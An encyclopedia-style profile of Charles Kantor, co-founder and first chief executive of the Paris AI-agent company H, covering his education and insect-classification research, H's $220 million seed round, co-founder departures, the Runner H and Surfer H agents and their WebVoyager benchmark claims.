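# Charles Kantor, co-founder and first chief executive of H Company

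## Who is Charles Kantor, and what did he do before H Company?

Charles Kantor is a French entrepreneur who co-founded H Company, a Paris artificial intelligence firm, and was its first chief executive. The firm, which was called Holistic AI until May 2024 and is unrelated to the London company of that name, builds AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering a prompt. Kantor came to public notice that month, when H announced a seed round of $220 million. A seed round is a company's first substantial sale of shares or debt to outside investors. In *French AI startup backed by Arnault plans to raise more funds*, Berthelot (2024) called the sum unusually large for a company without a product. In a Bloomberg News report that Advisor Perspectives (2024) republished, Kantor said H was working toward "full-AGI". AGI, or artificial general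 intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Jones (2025) reported in *After founders flee hot French AI startup* that H replaced Kantor as chief executive in June 2025.

Much of the published information about Kantor's earlier life comes from Kantor himself. The fullest account is *Revealed* (2025), a profile that Sifted, a European startup news site, published three weeks after his exit. It takes a good part of its chronology from his LinkedIn page and much of the rest from unnamed sources. Sifted gave his age as 26, so he was in his late teens or early twenties during nearly everything described below.

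### Education and Klass

Kantor's first degree was probably a bachelor's in pure mathematics at PSL, a Paris university that groups several older institutions. The Org's *Charles A. Kantor*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists the degree without a date. HumanX's *Charles Kantor*, a speaker biography for a technology conference, has the same text word for word, so it does not independently confirm the degree. Sifted does not mention PSL.

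According to his LinkedIn page, as reported by Sifted, Kantor took a master's in science and executive engineering at CentraleSupélec, a leading French engineering school, from 2019 to 2021. During that time he was also a research fellow at Harvard for six months. The Org lists the fellowship among his educational qualifications, although a research fellowship is a temporary post and not a degree.

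His research papers from the period back up part of this. *Over-MAP* (Kantor, Boussioux et al., 2021) lists CentraleSupélec as one of his affiliations but not Harvard, though it gives a Harvard e-mail address as his contact. This is consistent with a short stay at Harvard, but doesn't show what he worked on there or with whom. The paper also places him at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, which neither The Org nor Sifted mentions.

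The paper's remaining affiliation is Klass, which Sifted describes as a startup Kantor founded to monitor and analyse insect populations with AI. Sifted reports that in 2020 Klass won first prize for student projects from the French branch of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). An unnamed person close to Kantor at the time told Sifted that he was a "dynamic, efficient, goal-oriented" researcher and a good salesman.

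### The research

Kantor's papers are about fine-grained classification, which means sorting pictures into categories that look very similar, such as two related species of butterfly. Ecologists could use the many insect photographs that volunteers take to track changes in insect populations, but someone has to identify each insect correctly, and two species may differ only in a tiny detail.

*Over-MAP*, which appeared at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is about when to trust a computer's identification. Neural networks tend to assign high probabilities even to wrong answers. In wildlife photographs, the answer may also depend on the leaves and grass behind the animal. Kantor and his co-authors, Léonard Boussioux, Brice Rauby and Hugues Talbot, proposed checking whether the pixels that drove the answer lie on the animal.

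Their method compares two maps of the same photograph. An existing technique called Grad-CAM produces the first by working backwards from the network's output to the regions that counted most towards it. The second comes from Mask R-CNN, a separate network that outlines objects. The team started from a version trained on everyday objects and trained it further on wildlife pictures that they had annotated themselves. They then reduced each map to a set of pixels, X for the regions behind the classification and Y for the animal, and measured the overlap with two standard formulas:

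Dice coefficient = 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|)

Intersection over union = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

Both equal 0 when the sets share no pixels and 1 when they are identical. If the overlap falls below a chosen threshold, the system rejects the classification.

The team worked with 100,000 labelled pictures and kept a fifth of them for testing. Without a filter, the standard network labelled 79.5% of the test pictures correctly. With a threshold of 20% overlap, the filter kept 82.9% of the pictures, and the network labelled 87.1% of those correctly. The filter removed about 17 of every 100 pictures. The network had labelled roughly ten of those wrongly, almost half of its errors, and seven correctly.

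Stricter thresholds brought smaller gains. A 40% threshold raised accuracy to 90.6% but discarded more than half of the pictures, and a 60% threshold raised it to 91.9% but left only 12% of them. The paper says that accuracy keeps rising as the selection gets stricter, but this was true only of this network. The other network the team tested had an added attention module, which gives more weight to some parts of the image. Its accuracy went from 81.0% to 90.5% at the 20% threshold, then fell to 88.3% at 40%. The team also tried the attention module's own maps in place of Grad-CAM. This raised accuracy by about two percentage points after discarding some 70% of the pictures, and the team advised against using the maps to measure confidence.

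Any useful confidence score will raise accuracy if one drops the pictures that score lowest, and the easiest such score to obtain is the probability that the network already assigns to its answer. Kantor and his co-authors did not compare the overlap with that score, or with the more computationally demanding methods it was meant to improve on, so it is hard to say how much the overlap adds. They also left for later the simple check of looking through the rejected pictures to see whether they were noisy or ambiguous. The paper is inconsistent about practical use. In the abstract, the measure is "currently deployed" on widely used platforms, but in the conclusion, the tools are "in a deployment phase" at unnamed institutions.

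Kantor, Skreta and colleagues (2021), in *Geo-Spatiotemporal Features and Shape-Based Prior Knowledge for Fine-grained Imbalanced Data Classification*, tried to improve the identification itself. Two species may look the same in a photograph and yet live in different regions or fly in different months. The team therefore trained one network on the images and another on the longitude, latitude and date of each sighting, and multiplied their outputs:

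P(y | I, x) ∝ P(y | I) · P(y | x)

Here y is the species, I is the image, and x is the place and date. The formula assumes that, for a given species, the image is independent of the place and date. Under that assumption, it should strictly divide the product by P(y), the overall frequency of the species, because both factors already include it. Omitting the division biases the result towards common species, which matters in a collection as uneven as this one.

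The extra information helped all the same. Overall accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.4%. The average over species, which counts a rare species as heavily as a common one, rose from 59.9% to 65.3%. Location did most of the work, since adding the date to the coordinates brought less than one further point on either measure. (Readers who compare the two papers should know that they use the terms "micro" and "macro" accuracy in opposite senses.)

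Sifted says that Kantor co-wrote "a number of" papers with Klass, but there were fewer separate results than papers. *Gradient-Based Localization and Spatial Attention for Confidence Measure in Fine-Grained Recognition* is a two-page version of the *Over-MAP* experiment, and the paper on place and date repeats some of *Over-MAP*'s accuracy figures to the second decimal. Kantor's own share of the work is also hard to judge, because the papers do not describe each author's contribution. He is the first author on all three, but he and Marta Skreta have equal credit for the paper on place and date.

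As far as the published record shows, work in the field continued without Kantor. Mila's *Automated Monitoring of Insects (AMI)* describes a project that began in summer 2020 and now operates on three continents. David Rolnick, a co-author of the paper on place and date, told the German broadcaster DW that a week of testing sensors in Panama's rainforest had turned up 300 new species (*In Canada, researchers use AI to save the bugs*).

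### Stanford

Stanford admitted Kantor in 2021, according to Sifted, and he enrolled in a master's programme in computational and mathematical engineering. He won one of 12 places on Threshold Venture Fellows, a course on starting and financing fast-growing companies. Stanford University's *Threshold Venture Fellows* describes the course for the 2027 intake, which is open only to current master's students. Fellows meet weekly through the winter and spring terms, mostly at the Palo Alto offices of the investment firm Threshold Ventures, and each has two mentors, an executive and a former fellow. If the same rules and timetable applied in Kantor's day, his place is good evidence that he was a master's student, and he must have taken the course in the first half of 2022. Sifted understands that he dropped out after the course and returned to France at the end of that year.

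Others have described his time at Stanford quite differently. Four news articles mention it in passing: the Bloomberg report of May 2024, Dillet's *French AI Startup H Raises $220M Seed Round* (TechCrunch, 2024), a Euronews report (2024), and Davies's *France's H Company releases 3 new agentic models* (Euronews). Biographies also mention it, including one for the technology conference RAISE Summit and *Charles Kantor*, in Stanford University's online course catalogue.

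| Source | Date | Kantor's position at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor Perspectives (Bloomberg text) | May 2024 | Former computational mathematics student |
| Dillet | May 2024 | University researcher |
| Euronews | November 2024 | Researcher |
| Davies | June 2025 | University professor |
| The Org and HumanX | Undated | Teaching assistant and venture resident, January 2022 to 2023; Master of Science in Artificial Intelligence |
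| RAISE Summit | 2025 | Venture resident (present tense) and graduate |
| Stanford University (course catalogue) | Undated | Venture resident; no degree mentioned |
| Sifted | July 2025 | Master's student who left without finishing |

Several of these descriptions can be true at once. Master's students often work as teaching assistants, and one could also hold a venture residency, although none of the biographies explains what that title means. The Org lists the residency as ending in 2023, but RAISE Summit still listed Kantor in the post in 2025, when he was running a company in Paris. "Researcher" is a stretch but not absurd for a student who had published. However, his three papers date from before or around his arrival at Stanford, and none lists it as an affiliation.

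The title "professor" conflicts with the other evidence. Kantor was about 22 when he enrolled, no other source mentions a faculty post, and Euronews itself had called him a researcher seven months earlier. "Teaching assistant" may have become "professor" as the story was repeated, but that is a guess.

Kantor or people working for him probably supplied the biographies, as is usual for speaker biographies. The same probably goes for the one in the course catalogue, despite its Stanford address. It appears under the heading "Personal bio", calls him a "futurist" and one of the leading figures of the AI boom, and has no course listed beside it, so it is weak evidence of how Stanford itself would describe him. It is less clear where the journalists got "researcher". They may have taken it from H's own publicity.

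The accounts contradict each other on whether Kantor finished his master's. The dates fit either account, because a student who started in autumn 2021 could have finished by the end of 2022. Sifted relied on unnamed sources, and neither it nor the biographies cite the university's degree records, which would settle the matter. Sifted's account, that he did not finish, looks more likely. The Org names a degree in artificial intelligence, whereas Sifted, Bloomberg and the catalogue entry all say he studied computational mathematics. The catalogue entry also emphasizes his achievements but lists no Stanford degree.

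## How did Kantor come to found Holistic AI with four DeepMind researchers?

About a year after returning to France, Kantor had a company and four co-founders from Google DeepMind. Sifted is almost the only source on how he recruited them, and the only participant it names is Michaël Obadia, a Paris headhunter for technology firms.

Obadia says he helped Kantor at the start of the project in 2023, and that Kantor wanted it to be large from the beginning. He recalls Kantor saying "I am not interested in a $3m seed round" and thinking the project was not worth trying without a top-level team. Obadia had worked on Kantor's side and spoke after H had raised $220 million, so he may have remembered Kantor's bold remarks better than his doubtful ones.

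Kantor found his team through many hours of cold-calling. In the summer of 2023 he reached Karl Tuyls, Julien Perolat, Daan Wierstra and Laurent Sifre, who all still worked at DeepMind. Sifted understands that Sifre joined the project towards the end of that year. It does not give dates for the other three, and it quotes none of the four on why they left established careers to join a founder in his mid-twenties.

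### The four scientists

Accel's *Building Foundational Models to Generate Actions* (2024) describes their work most fully. Accel, an American venture capital firm, led the seed round and so had reason to praise the team, but Dillet lists much of the same work.

- Laurent Sifre spent ten years at DeepMind. He worked on AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and later on Google's Gemini models. At H he was to be chief technology officer.
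- Karl Tuyls led DeepMind's game theory and multi-agent teams from 2017. His projects included TacticAI, which advises football coaches on corner kicks. He was to run research and operations.
- Julien Perolat co-led the technical work on DeepNash, a program that beat expert players at Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. He was to be "chief multi-agent officer".
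- Daan Wierstra was a founding researcher at DeepMind and led a team of more than 100 people there. He was to be chief scientist, but in May 2024 he was still some months from joining.

Sifre's connection to Arthur Mensch, whom he had managed at DeepMind, also mattered to investors. Mensch went on to co-found Mistral, a Paris company that builds language models and had raised €105 million in its seed round in 2023.

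### From Holistic AI to H

Bloomberg News broke the story on 19 January 2024. Reuters summarized it the next day in *Google DeepMind scientists in talks to leave and form AI startup* (2024), which names Sifre and Tuyls as the founders and does not mention Kantor. The two scientists had already given notice at DeepMind and were discussing a funding round that could exceed €200 million, then about $218 million. The company was called Holistic at the time.

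The founders announced the new name, H, on 21 May 2024, together with the seed round. They had evidently chosen it earlier, because the American software company UiPath, one of the investors, used it on 10 May in its *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the US stock market regulator. The press was still writing "Holistic AI" that week. The firm's legal name is H.ai SAS, according to SiliconANGLE's *H, a new Paris-based AI startup, raises $220M from prominent investors* (2024). In his launch statement, quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *France* (2024), Kantor played on the letter by calling the company's AI "H-olistic and H-umane". He did not explain the name change there. The founders may have wanted to avoid confusion with the London firm. Bloomberg had already distinguished the two companies in January, according to PYMNTS's *Paris-Based Holistic Raises $200 Million to Develop AI Model*.

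Sources also disagree about the year the company began. Kantor's LinkedIn profile dates it to September 2023, according to Sifted, and his HumanX biography gives the same month. Accel puts it "towards the end of 2023", as does *The “H” company raises $220 million* (2024), by H's law firm, Goodwin. But Sifted wrote in May 2024, in an article that the Italian site BeBeez republished, that the team had founded H "earlier this year". Creandum, a Stockholm investment firm that invested in the round, also gives 2024 on its portfolio page, *The next frontier of generative AI*.

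The sources are probably dating different events. Kantor was working on the project by September 2023, and Sifre signed up late that year. In January 2024, Sifre and Tuyls were still leaving DeepMind, and the public had only just heard of the company. The date of legal registration would help settle this. Sifted cites the company's creation documents for the founders' shares, but doesn't give their date. For now, 2023 is the better answer, because Accel and Goodwin would both have had to look at the company's papers before the deal, and neither had an obvious reason to make the company seem older.

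### The pitch

The founders built their pitch around multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents interact with and learn from one another. According to a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives, they told investors that this approach would take them "beyond" language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Bloomberg had described their presentation two weeks earlier, in an article The Star carried as *DeepMind alumni raise US$200mil funding round for Holistic AI*. In the presentation, the founders promised AI with memory, planning and "tactical decision-making", and wrote, "We build genuine AGI capabilities." They planned to use the money to train a model and then sell to several industries.

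One of the investors, Fritjofsson (2024), explained most clearly how this was supposed to work, in *Backing H Company* on Creandum's website. H would start by training specialised models, each in its own environment, such as a game, until each model could carry out a long series of actions to reach a goal. The models would then work together and learn from each other. Fritjofsson expected this to improve their memory and reasoning and reduce hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. H would apply the result to one industry at a time. Fritjofsson gave medicine and law as examples of fields that general language models did not always suit.

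The plan's weak point is the move from games to work. Bloomberg noted that developers had so far used the multi-agent method mostly in video games. A program can learn Stratego by playing against itself because the rules are fixed and somebody wins. It is much less obvious how to score an agent that has handled an insurance claim or drafted a contract, and without a score, it is hard to train one the same way. Fritjofsson doesn't address this, and he cites no experiment in which cooperation between agents reduced hallucinations. SiliconANGLE observed that H had published no technical information about its software. Investors may have seen more in private, though Accel writes that it decided after "just a few deep-dive meetings". The plan also depended heavily on Tuyls and Perolat, the two multi-agent specialists, who both left within months.

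Some of the investors wanted something more practical. Accel had been looking for a team that could build models to automate business tasks. It thought these models would need to take in more information at once, and to reason and set priorities better, than existing language models could. UiPath sells software that automates repetitive office work. Tech.eu's *Ex-Deepmind employees raise $220M for "AGI" model* quotes UiPath's co-founder Daniel Dines as looking forward to H's "action models", H's name for models trained to act as well as produce text.

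Dines described the ultimate goal as "artificial general intelligence for business automation". The phrase is strange, since a truly general intelligence would not be confined to business automation, but it combines the two things H was offering, a product that companies might buy fairly soon and a research goal that nobody had reached. Kantor's own statement also paired the goal of reaching AGI with the aim to "drive the productivity of billions forward".

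### The money

In early May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Holistic AI had closed the first part of a $200 million funding round. Its unnamed sources said that investors had agreed to put in $80 million in exchange for shares and $120 million as convertible debt, a loan that the lender can later turn into shares under agreed conditions. The company wanted the money mainly for computing power. Convertible debt lets founders give up fewer shares at the start. Lenders can still become shareholders if the company succeeds, and if it fails they normally get their money back before shareholders do.

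When H announced the round two weeks later, the total had grown to $220 million. H declined to comment on the split. If the proportions stayed the same, about $88 million was equity and $132 million was debt. But Sifted reported in May 2024 that the convertible part was "up to $120m", which would leave at least $100 million in equity. Either way, more than half of the $220 million was probably borrowed.

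Even so, Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised the investor FirstMark, described it in *Latham Advises FirstMark Capital on US$220 Million Seed Fundraising of H Company* (2024) as the largest seed financing in France up to then. Besides Accel and UiPath, the investors included Amazon, Samsung and Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. Several billionaires also invested: former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel, Yuri Milner, and Bernard Arnault through his fund Aglaé Ventures. The other investment firms were FirstMark, Elaia Partners, Eurazeo, Creandum, Motier Ventures and Visionaries Club.

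More is public about UiPath's investment than about the others' because UiPath is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and has to report to its shareholders. On 3 May 2024 it agreed to invest about $35.2 million, or 16% of the eventual total, in a mix of shares and convertible bonds. Bloomberg, citing a company filing, reported $32.5 million, probably because someone swapped two digits. SiliconANGLE repeated Bloomberg's figure.

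UiPath's quarterly accounts also indicate roughly how it split its money between shares and bonds. At the end of July 2024 it valued its H bonds at $12.1 million. Over the previous six months its shareholdings in private companies had risen from $1.5 million to $25.4 million. UiPath does not name H when reporting those shareholdings, but the increase and the bonds total $36 million, very close to what it had promised. If nearly all of the increase was H, about two-thirds of UiPath's money bought shares, compared with roughly 40% for the round as a whole, and other investors would have relied more on debt.

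### The founders' shares

Sifted found in the company's creation documents that Kantor, Tuyls and Sifre each started with 27.8% of H, and Wierstra with 14.4%. Sifted does not say who held the remaining 2.2%, and it gives no figure for Perolat, only that he had a "founding member role". No founder had a majority, but any two of Kantor, Tuyls and Sifre together did, assuming one vote per share.

French Tech Journal, a newsletter on French startups, wrote in May 2024 that Kantor was the largest shareholder "according to financial filings". Sifted's figures show him tied with two others for the largest stake. Both could be right if shares changed hands between the company's creation and the seed round, or the newsletter may have overlooked the tie.

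The new investors' shares reduced everyone's percentage. How far depends on whether the reported valuation of $370 million was the company's value before the $80 million in equity came in or after it. The Bloomberg text does not specify. Bloomberg Law's *DeepMind Alumni Raise $200 Million Round for Holistic AI* (2024) has the wording that the round "values the company at $370 million", which doesn't settle it either. In millions of dollars, Kantor's stake after the round would have been:

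Value before the investment: 27.8% × 370 / (370 + 80) ≈ 22.9%

Value after the investment: 27.8% × (370 − 80) / 370 ≈ 21.8%

So Kantor would have given up about five or six percentage points. This estimate assumes that he still had his initial 27.8% when the round began and that H issued no other new shares, for example to employees. It also leaves out the convertible debt, which could affect his stake more than the uncertainty about the valuation. If lenders converted the whole $120 million into shares at the same price, his stake would fall to about 18% in the first case and 16% in the second. The conversion terms are not public, and lenders often get a discount, which would reduce his stake further.

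### Why investors paid so much

Most of the people who spoke to Sifted about the round attributed it to the scientists. One backer said "everybody was over-excited to be a part of it" because of the team, and a person with direct knowledge of the matter said the team's reputation had brought in the money. Mistral's success also made investors more eager, especially given Sifre's link to Mensch. One of them said "everybody thought it was going to be the next Mistral."

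Another investor claimed that Accel "absolutely needed to do its own Mistral" and that H came along at the right moment. This investor has no stake in H and was describing a competitor's motives, and Accel did not reply to Sifted's request for comment. The claim is still plausible because, according to Bloomberg, Accel had not yet invested in startups such as OpenAI and Mistral, which build large general-purpose models that others adapt.

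The January report also supports this explanation. Investors were already discussing more than €200 million with Sifre and Tuyls, and as far as one can tell from Reuters, the story did not mention Kantor. He may well have taken part in the talks, but his involvement was not why they were reported.

Others give Kantor more of the credit. A former H employee told Sifted that raising money is "what he does" and that nobody could deny he was good at it. An investor in H who had always dealt with both Kantor and Sifre thought it was clear from the start that Kantor was "the boss on the business side". Fritjofsson described H as "led by Charles Kantor and Karl Tuyls". The promotional biography in Stanford University's course catalogue also credits Kantor with raising the money. But a source close to him said some investors stayed out of the round because they disliked his secrecy.

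The scientists' reputation better explains the price. Kantor's record consisted of Klass and a few papers on classifying insects, which would hardly have persuaded investors to put $220 million into a company without a product. If Sifted is right about the cold calls, his contribution was to put together the team that investors were keen to back. His co-founders seem to have valued this, since Tuyls and Sifre each accepted a stake no larger than his, though they could surely have raised money without him. It is less clear whether they would have left DeepMind anyway, because Mensch had just shown how much money a former DeepMind researcher could raise in Paris, and they may already have been thinking about it when Kantor called.

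## What did Kantor do and say as chief executive?

### The co-founders leave

On 23 August 2024, three months after the seed round, H announced on LinkedIn that three of Kantor's four co-founders, Karl Tuyls, Daan Wierstra and Julien Perolat, were leaving because of "operational differences". Kantor and Laurent Sifre would lead the company. In the post, quoted in PYMNTS's *3 Co-Founders Leave French AI Startup H Amid ‘Operational Differences’*, H called the decision difficult but said that everyone involved agreed with it.

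Tuyls told The Information, a technology news site, that the founders had "business disagreements", according to Bloomberg's *Billionaire-Backed French AI Startup H Loses Most Co-Founders Months After Forming* (2024). The Decoder, an AI news site, gives the quote as "operational and business disagreements". Kantor was brief whenever reporters raised the subject. He told Berthelot that November, "This is the past." In June 2025 he told Davies that there had been a "strategic disalignment", and that the three were now "ambassadors of the company".

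The words "business" and "strategic" suggest a dispute about what H should do as well as how to run it, but neither man gave details. The company may have been moving away from the multi-agent research that Tuyls and Perolat specialised in. Its first product, announced three months later, was a web agent that did not obviously draw on the plan to train agents in games. But Philippe Botteri, the Accel partner on H's board, told Bloomberg that the company's roadmap and vision "remained unchanged", though an investor would probably want to say that after the loss of three founders, whether or not it was true.

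The three may have stepped back well before August. People close to the company told Sifted in early 2025 that they had not been actively involved for months, and that some employees had never met them. If so, they were already stepping back around the time H announced $220 million in funding, which investors had provided largely because of their reputations. Wierstra had not yet started in May. But these sources had some reason to play down the loss. In an internal note seen by Sifted, an investor called the third quarter of 2024 "challenging", predicted that Wierstra would be hard to replace, and said H had "digested" the change by the fourth quarter. Two sources said that only two or three employees left because of it.

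Kantor may not have been the sole chief executive before the split. The Decoder, drawing on The Information, calls him and Tuyls co-chief executives. Fritjofsson wrote in May 2024 that the two men led the company, but the same post listed Kantor as chief executive and Tuyls as head of research operations. Tech.eu also named only Kantor as chief executive that month. Kantor probably held the title alone and shared much of the authority, which would fit their equal shareholdings. After August, he was clearly the only chief executive. In a press release that November, H described itself as founded by Kantor and Sifre, leaving out the other three founders.

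### Runner H

In its August post, H promised a series of models and products by the end of the year. It announced the first, Runner H, on 19 November 2024, the date on FirstMark's *H Company Launches Runner H* (2024). Developers could join a waiting list for a private beta, a test version for selected users.

Runner H was a computer-use agent, an AI agent that operates software through the screen by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. Programs normally communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), which someone has to build and maintain for each service. *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (Andreux, Baldas Skuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent that works from the screen can in principle use any website without an API. Kantor is one of the paper's 44 authors, all from H. The agent depends on one of H's action models. Given a screenshot and the instruction "click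 the add to cart button", for example, the model works out where on the screen to click.

H first aimed the product at web developers, who often write scripts to test websites. A script that looks for a button in a particular place in a page's code fails when someone redesigns the page. With Runner H, a developer would describe the test in ordinary language, and the agent would build it and repair it after a redesign. In the press release, H also proposed using Runner H to handle job applications and bill dental insurers. The public demonstration video showed a simpler task, in which the agent browsed Apple's website to find the slogan for its latest watches.

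H claimed in a press release that Runner H outperformed Computer Use, a rival product from the American AI company Anthropic, by 29% on WebVoyager, a public test of web tasks. The release does not specify whether this meant 29 percentage points or a score 29% higher. It also gives the size of H's vision model as 2 billion parameters in one paragraph and 3 billion in another.

Kantor told Berthelot that H had less money than its competitors and would need more. He said the next funding round might come "in the next few months" and that H would release more products before the end of the year. Neither happened on that schedule. The next products came out in June 2025, when H's press releases still gave its total funding as $220 million.

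### Investors' complaints

By early 2025 some people around H were unhappy. Two sources close to the business told Sifted that investors were getting few updates on the company's progress and plans, except for those with a board seat, such as Botteri. Another source, who knew the company's operations, said that H had cancelled planned releases, that management lacked "firm decision-making", and that the company's direction was unclear while others were publishing results for their agents. OpenAI had launched its computer-use agent, Operator, at the start of the year.

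Some of the evidence in the article was favourable. The source who criticised management thought the technology performed well. Another said that good feedback on Runner H had "calmed" concerns about the co-founders' exit. That source thought the company was in a much better position than six months earlier, though there was "still everything to do". The investor's note described a strong partnership with UiPath and enough cash to last more than three years.

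The complaint about missed releases is the easiest to check, and it is accurate. H had publicly promised several products for 2024 and delivered one, to a limited group. It is less clear how much of this was Kantor's fault, because Sifre ran the technical side and the source blamed "management" as a whole. H's cash position is also compatible with Kantor's wish to raise more money. Even if H still had the full $220 million, having three years of cash would mean spending no more than about $73 million a year, which is not much for a company that wanted to compete with OpenAI and Google.

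The workforce nearly tripled during Kantor's tenure. H had 25 engineers and scientists in May 2024, according to Tech.eu, and "almost 40" engineers and researchers in August, according to the company's LinkedIn post. The investor's note lists only 35 employees for the third quarter, perhaps because it counted after the departures. Kantor told Berthelot in November that H had 50 people, including sales staff, and by June 2025 there were about 70 in Paris and London. LinkedIn data that Sifted saw in early 2025 suggested that nine employees had left in the previous six months.

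### Mithril Security

H also bought another Paris startup, Mithril Security, without announcing it. Sifted dates the purchase to the second half of 2024, but Dealroom, a startup database, gives May 2025. The earlier date is more likely, because Sifted's article based on an interview with Kantor about the deal also places it in 2024. Dealroom may have recorded the month the news came out.

Mithril made tools for building web agents, which was close to H's own business, and tools for protecting privacy when people use AI. In Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (2025), Kantor said that H bought the company for security and for "talent in that field". The web agent product "was not our angle", he said, and H did not use it. He did not say which protections, if any, Mithril's staff had since added to H's agents.

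### Three agents in June 2025

On 3 June 2025, ten days before H announced his replacement, Kantor launched three products.

- Runner H was now an "orchestrating agent", in Kantor's words. It connected to services such as Google Drive, Notion and Slack, divided a request into parts and passed them to more specialised agents. A user could ask it to plan a holiday or to put live data into a spreadsheet and send it to colleagues. H offered a limited version free to consumers and larger deployments to companies.
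- Surfer H browsed the web. It could look up a company's latest financial results or search for job advertisements in one industry, either on its own or on Runner H's behalf.
- Tester H turned a written description of how a website or app should behave into automatic tests. According to FirstMark's *Powering the Agentic AI Era* (2025), it was still in private beta, for business customers. Davies reports that it could also draft replies to e-mails.

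Runner H now handed out work to other programs. In that limited sense, several agents were working together, as in the founders' original pitch. H did not claim that the agents learned from one another.

Kantor said that H was already earning some revenue from companies that had tested Runner H. He gave no amount.

### The WebVoyager score

The launch publicity relied heavily on two figures for Surfer H, which completed 92.2% of WebVoyager tasks at $0.13 each. Andreux and colleagues describe how they got these figures.

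Surfer H consists of a policy, a localizer and a validator. The policy looks at recent screenshots and its own notes and chooses the next action from a short list that includes clicking, typing, scrolling and going back. To click on something, it describes the item in words, and the localizer finds its position on the screen. When the policy proposes an answer, the validator checks it against the screenshots. If the validator rejects the answer, it explains why, and the agent tries again with that explanation in its notes.

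H trained its own family of models, Holo1, to do all three jobs. But the 92.2% result used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the validator and allowed the agent up to ten attempts at each task. The larger Holo1 model, with 7 billion parameters, is both the policy and the localizer in every row below except the last, where GPT-4.1 is the policy and the smaller Holo1 model is the localizer.

| Validator and training | Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
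|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 69.6% | $0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 80.8% | $0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 88.2% | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 92.2% | $0.13 |
| Holo1 checks its own answers | 10 | 80.4% | $0.06 |
| GPT-4o; policy not trained on WebVoyager's tasks | 10 | 87.7% | Not given |
| GPT-4o; GPT-4.1 as policy | 10 | 92.0% | $0.54 |

Extra attempts are a legitimate way to improve an agent, since the user sees only the final answer and the price includes the failures. The training is a bigger problem. H had let its agent practise on the 643 tasks in WebVoyager and trained Holo1 on the successful runs, so the model had already seen the test. To its credit, the team measured the effect and found that without that practice the score fell to 87.7%, about the same as the 87% OpenAI had reported for Operator. The comparison with Operator is rough anyway, because H used its rivals' published scores, which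 came from other dates, slightly different websites and different marking methods.

Kantor claimed more for Holo-1 than the paper did. In a press release for Amazon's online software marketplace, H Company (2025) quoted him as saying that customers could use Holo-1 to build systems with "92.2% accuracy on real-world web tasks" for $0.13 per task. A customer who used only Holo-1 should have expected about 80%, because the 92.2% result relied on OpenAI's model to check the answers.

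He also told Sifted that Holo1 was 5.5 times cheaper than its competitors "on average". In its launch announcement, H Company (2025) had written "up to 5.5x" and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The figure probably comes from running Surfer H with GPT-4o as its policy, which cost $0.71 per task, about 5.5 times as much as with Holo1. Surfer H cost about 4 times as much with GPT-4.1 as with Holo1, and almost the same with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which completed far fewer tasks. Andreux and colleagues give no cost for any Anthropic model or for the rivals' own agents.

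Still, matching GPT-4.1 at a quarter of the cost with a small model was a good result for a company of 70 people, and H let anyone download the model. The record was soon beaten. By October 2025, after Kantor had left, H's next agent had reached 97.1%, up from a previous best of 93.9%, according to *Surfer 2* (2025).

### AGI and robotics

Kantor rarely spoke to the press. He talked to Bloomberg in November 2024, so Sifted's profile exaggerates slightly when it says he avoided interviews until June 2025. Most of his published statements are short quotations in press releases and launch-day articles.

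Kantor's stated goal grew more ambitious as H's products became more practical. In May 2024 it was "full-AGI". By November H was calling Runner H a significant step toward artificial superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intelligence. At the June launch, H Company (2025) again wrote that its products laid the foundation for superintelligence. In these statements, Kantor did not explain how an agent that fills in web forms would lead to superintelligence, or what result would count as progress. A high score on WebVoyager is weak evidence of such progress, because its tasks mostly involve finding information on 15 common websites.

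He was a little more concrete about robotics. He told Davies that agents would be "the heart" of many fields, including computer games and simulated worlds, and that "the software part of robotics" would rest on agents and superintelligence. The claim about robotics has some basis, since a robot also has to interpret images, plan and choose actions. But a robot has to control continuous movement, often without time to pause, and can't simply go back after a mistake such as dropping something, whereas Surfer H chooses from a handful of actions and can wait for a page to load. Kantor did not discuss these differences or say that H was working on them.

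### Human control

Kantor told Davies that humans would "always be at the centre" of H's models. With e-mail, for example, he said the agent could read a user's messages and draft replies, but only the user could send them.

This rule is sensible because the user sees the text before it can do any harm, but H probably did not apply it to all its products. On launch day, FirstMark wrote that Runner H could apply for jobs on a user's behalf, and could add a potential customer to a sales database and "send a follow-up email". In its November press release, H had likewise promised that Runner H would send follow-ups to job applicants and submit insurance claims, though "under human oversight". Runner H may have asked for permission before each of these steps, but neither text mentions it. In Davies's article, the rule about sending appears in the description of Tester H, so it may have covered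 only that product.

Surfer H is harder to supervise in this way. A browsing agent has to act many times before it has anything to show the user, and some clicks, such as one that confirms an order, are hard to undo. In the design Andreux and colleagues describe, the agent cannot ask the user questions, and another AI model checks its answer. A human could review the result only after the agent had finished.

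### Jobs and Europe

Kantor called agents "a generation of teammates that can augment our productivity" and said automating dull tasks would free time for creativity and "meaningful human connections". He used H's agents himself to prepare bills, e-mails and marketing material, which he then reviewed.

H made a blunter sales pitch in its November press release, saying Runner H could automate a company's "entire recruitment process with a single prompt" and take over billing work that companies paid outside firms to do. Both claims can be true, since a recruiter with an agent may get more done while the company needs fewer recruiters. In his published remarks to Bloomberg, Euronews and Sifted, Kantor did not say which jobs he expected to disappear or what should happen to the people who held them.

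Four days after the launch, the French magazine Le Point ran an article by Guillaume Grallet about Kantor's view that Europe could become the leader in agentic AI. Its headline, as given in the encyclopedia article *H (company)*, called him "the French Sam Altman", after OpenAI's chief executive. The nickname is in quotation marks in the headline, so someone other than Grallet may have coined it. Kantor's biography in Stanford University's course catalogue repeats the nickname and credits Le Point.

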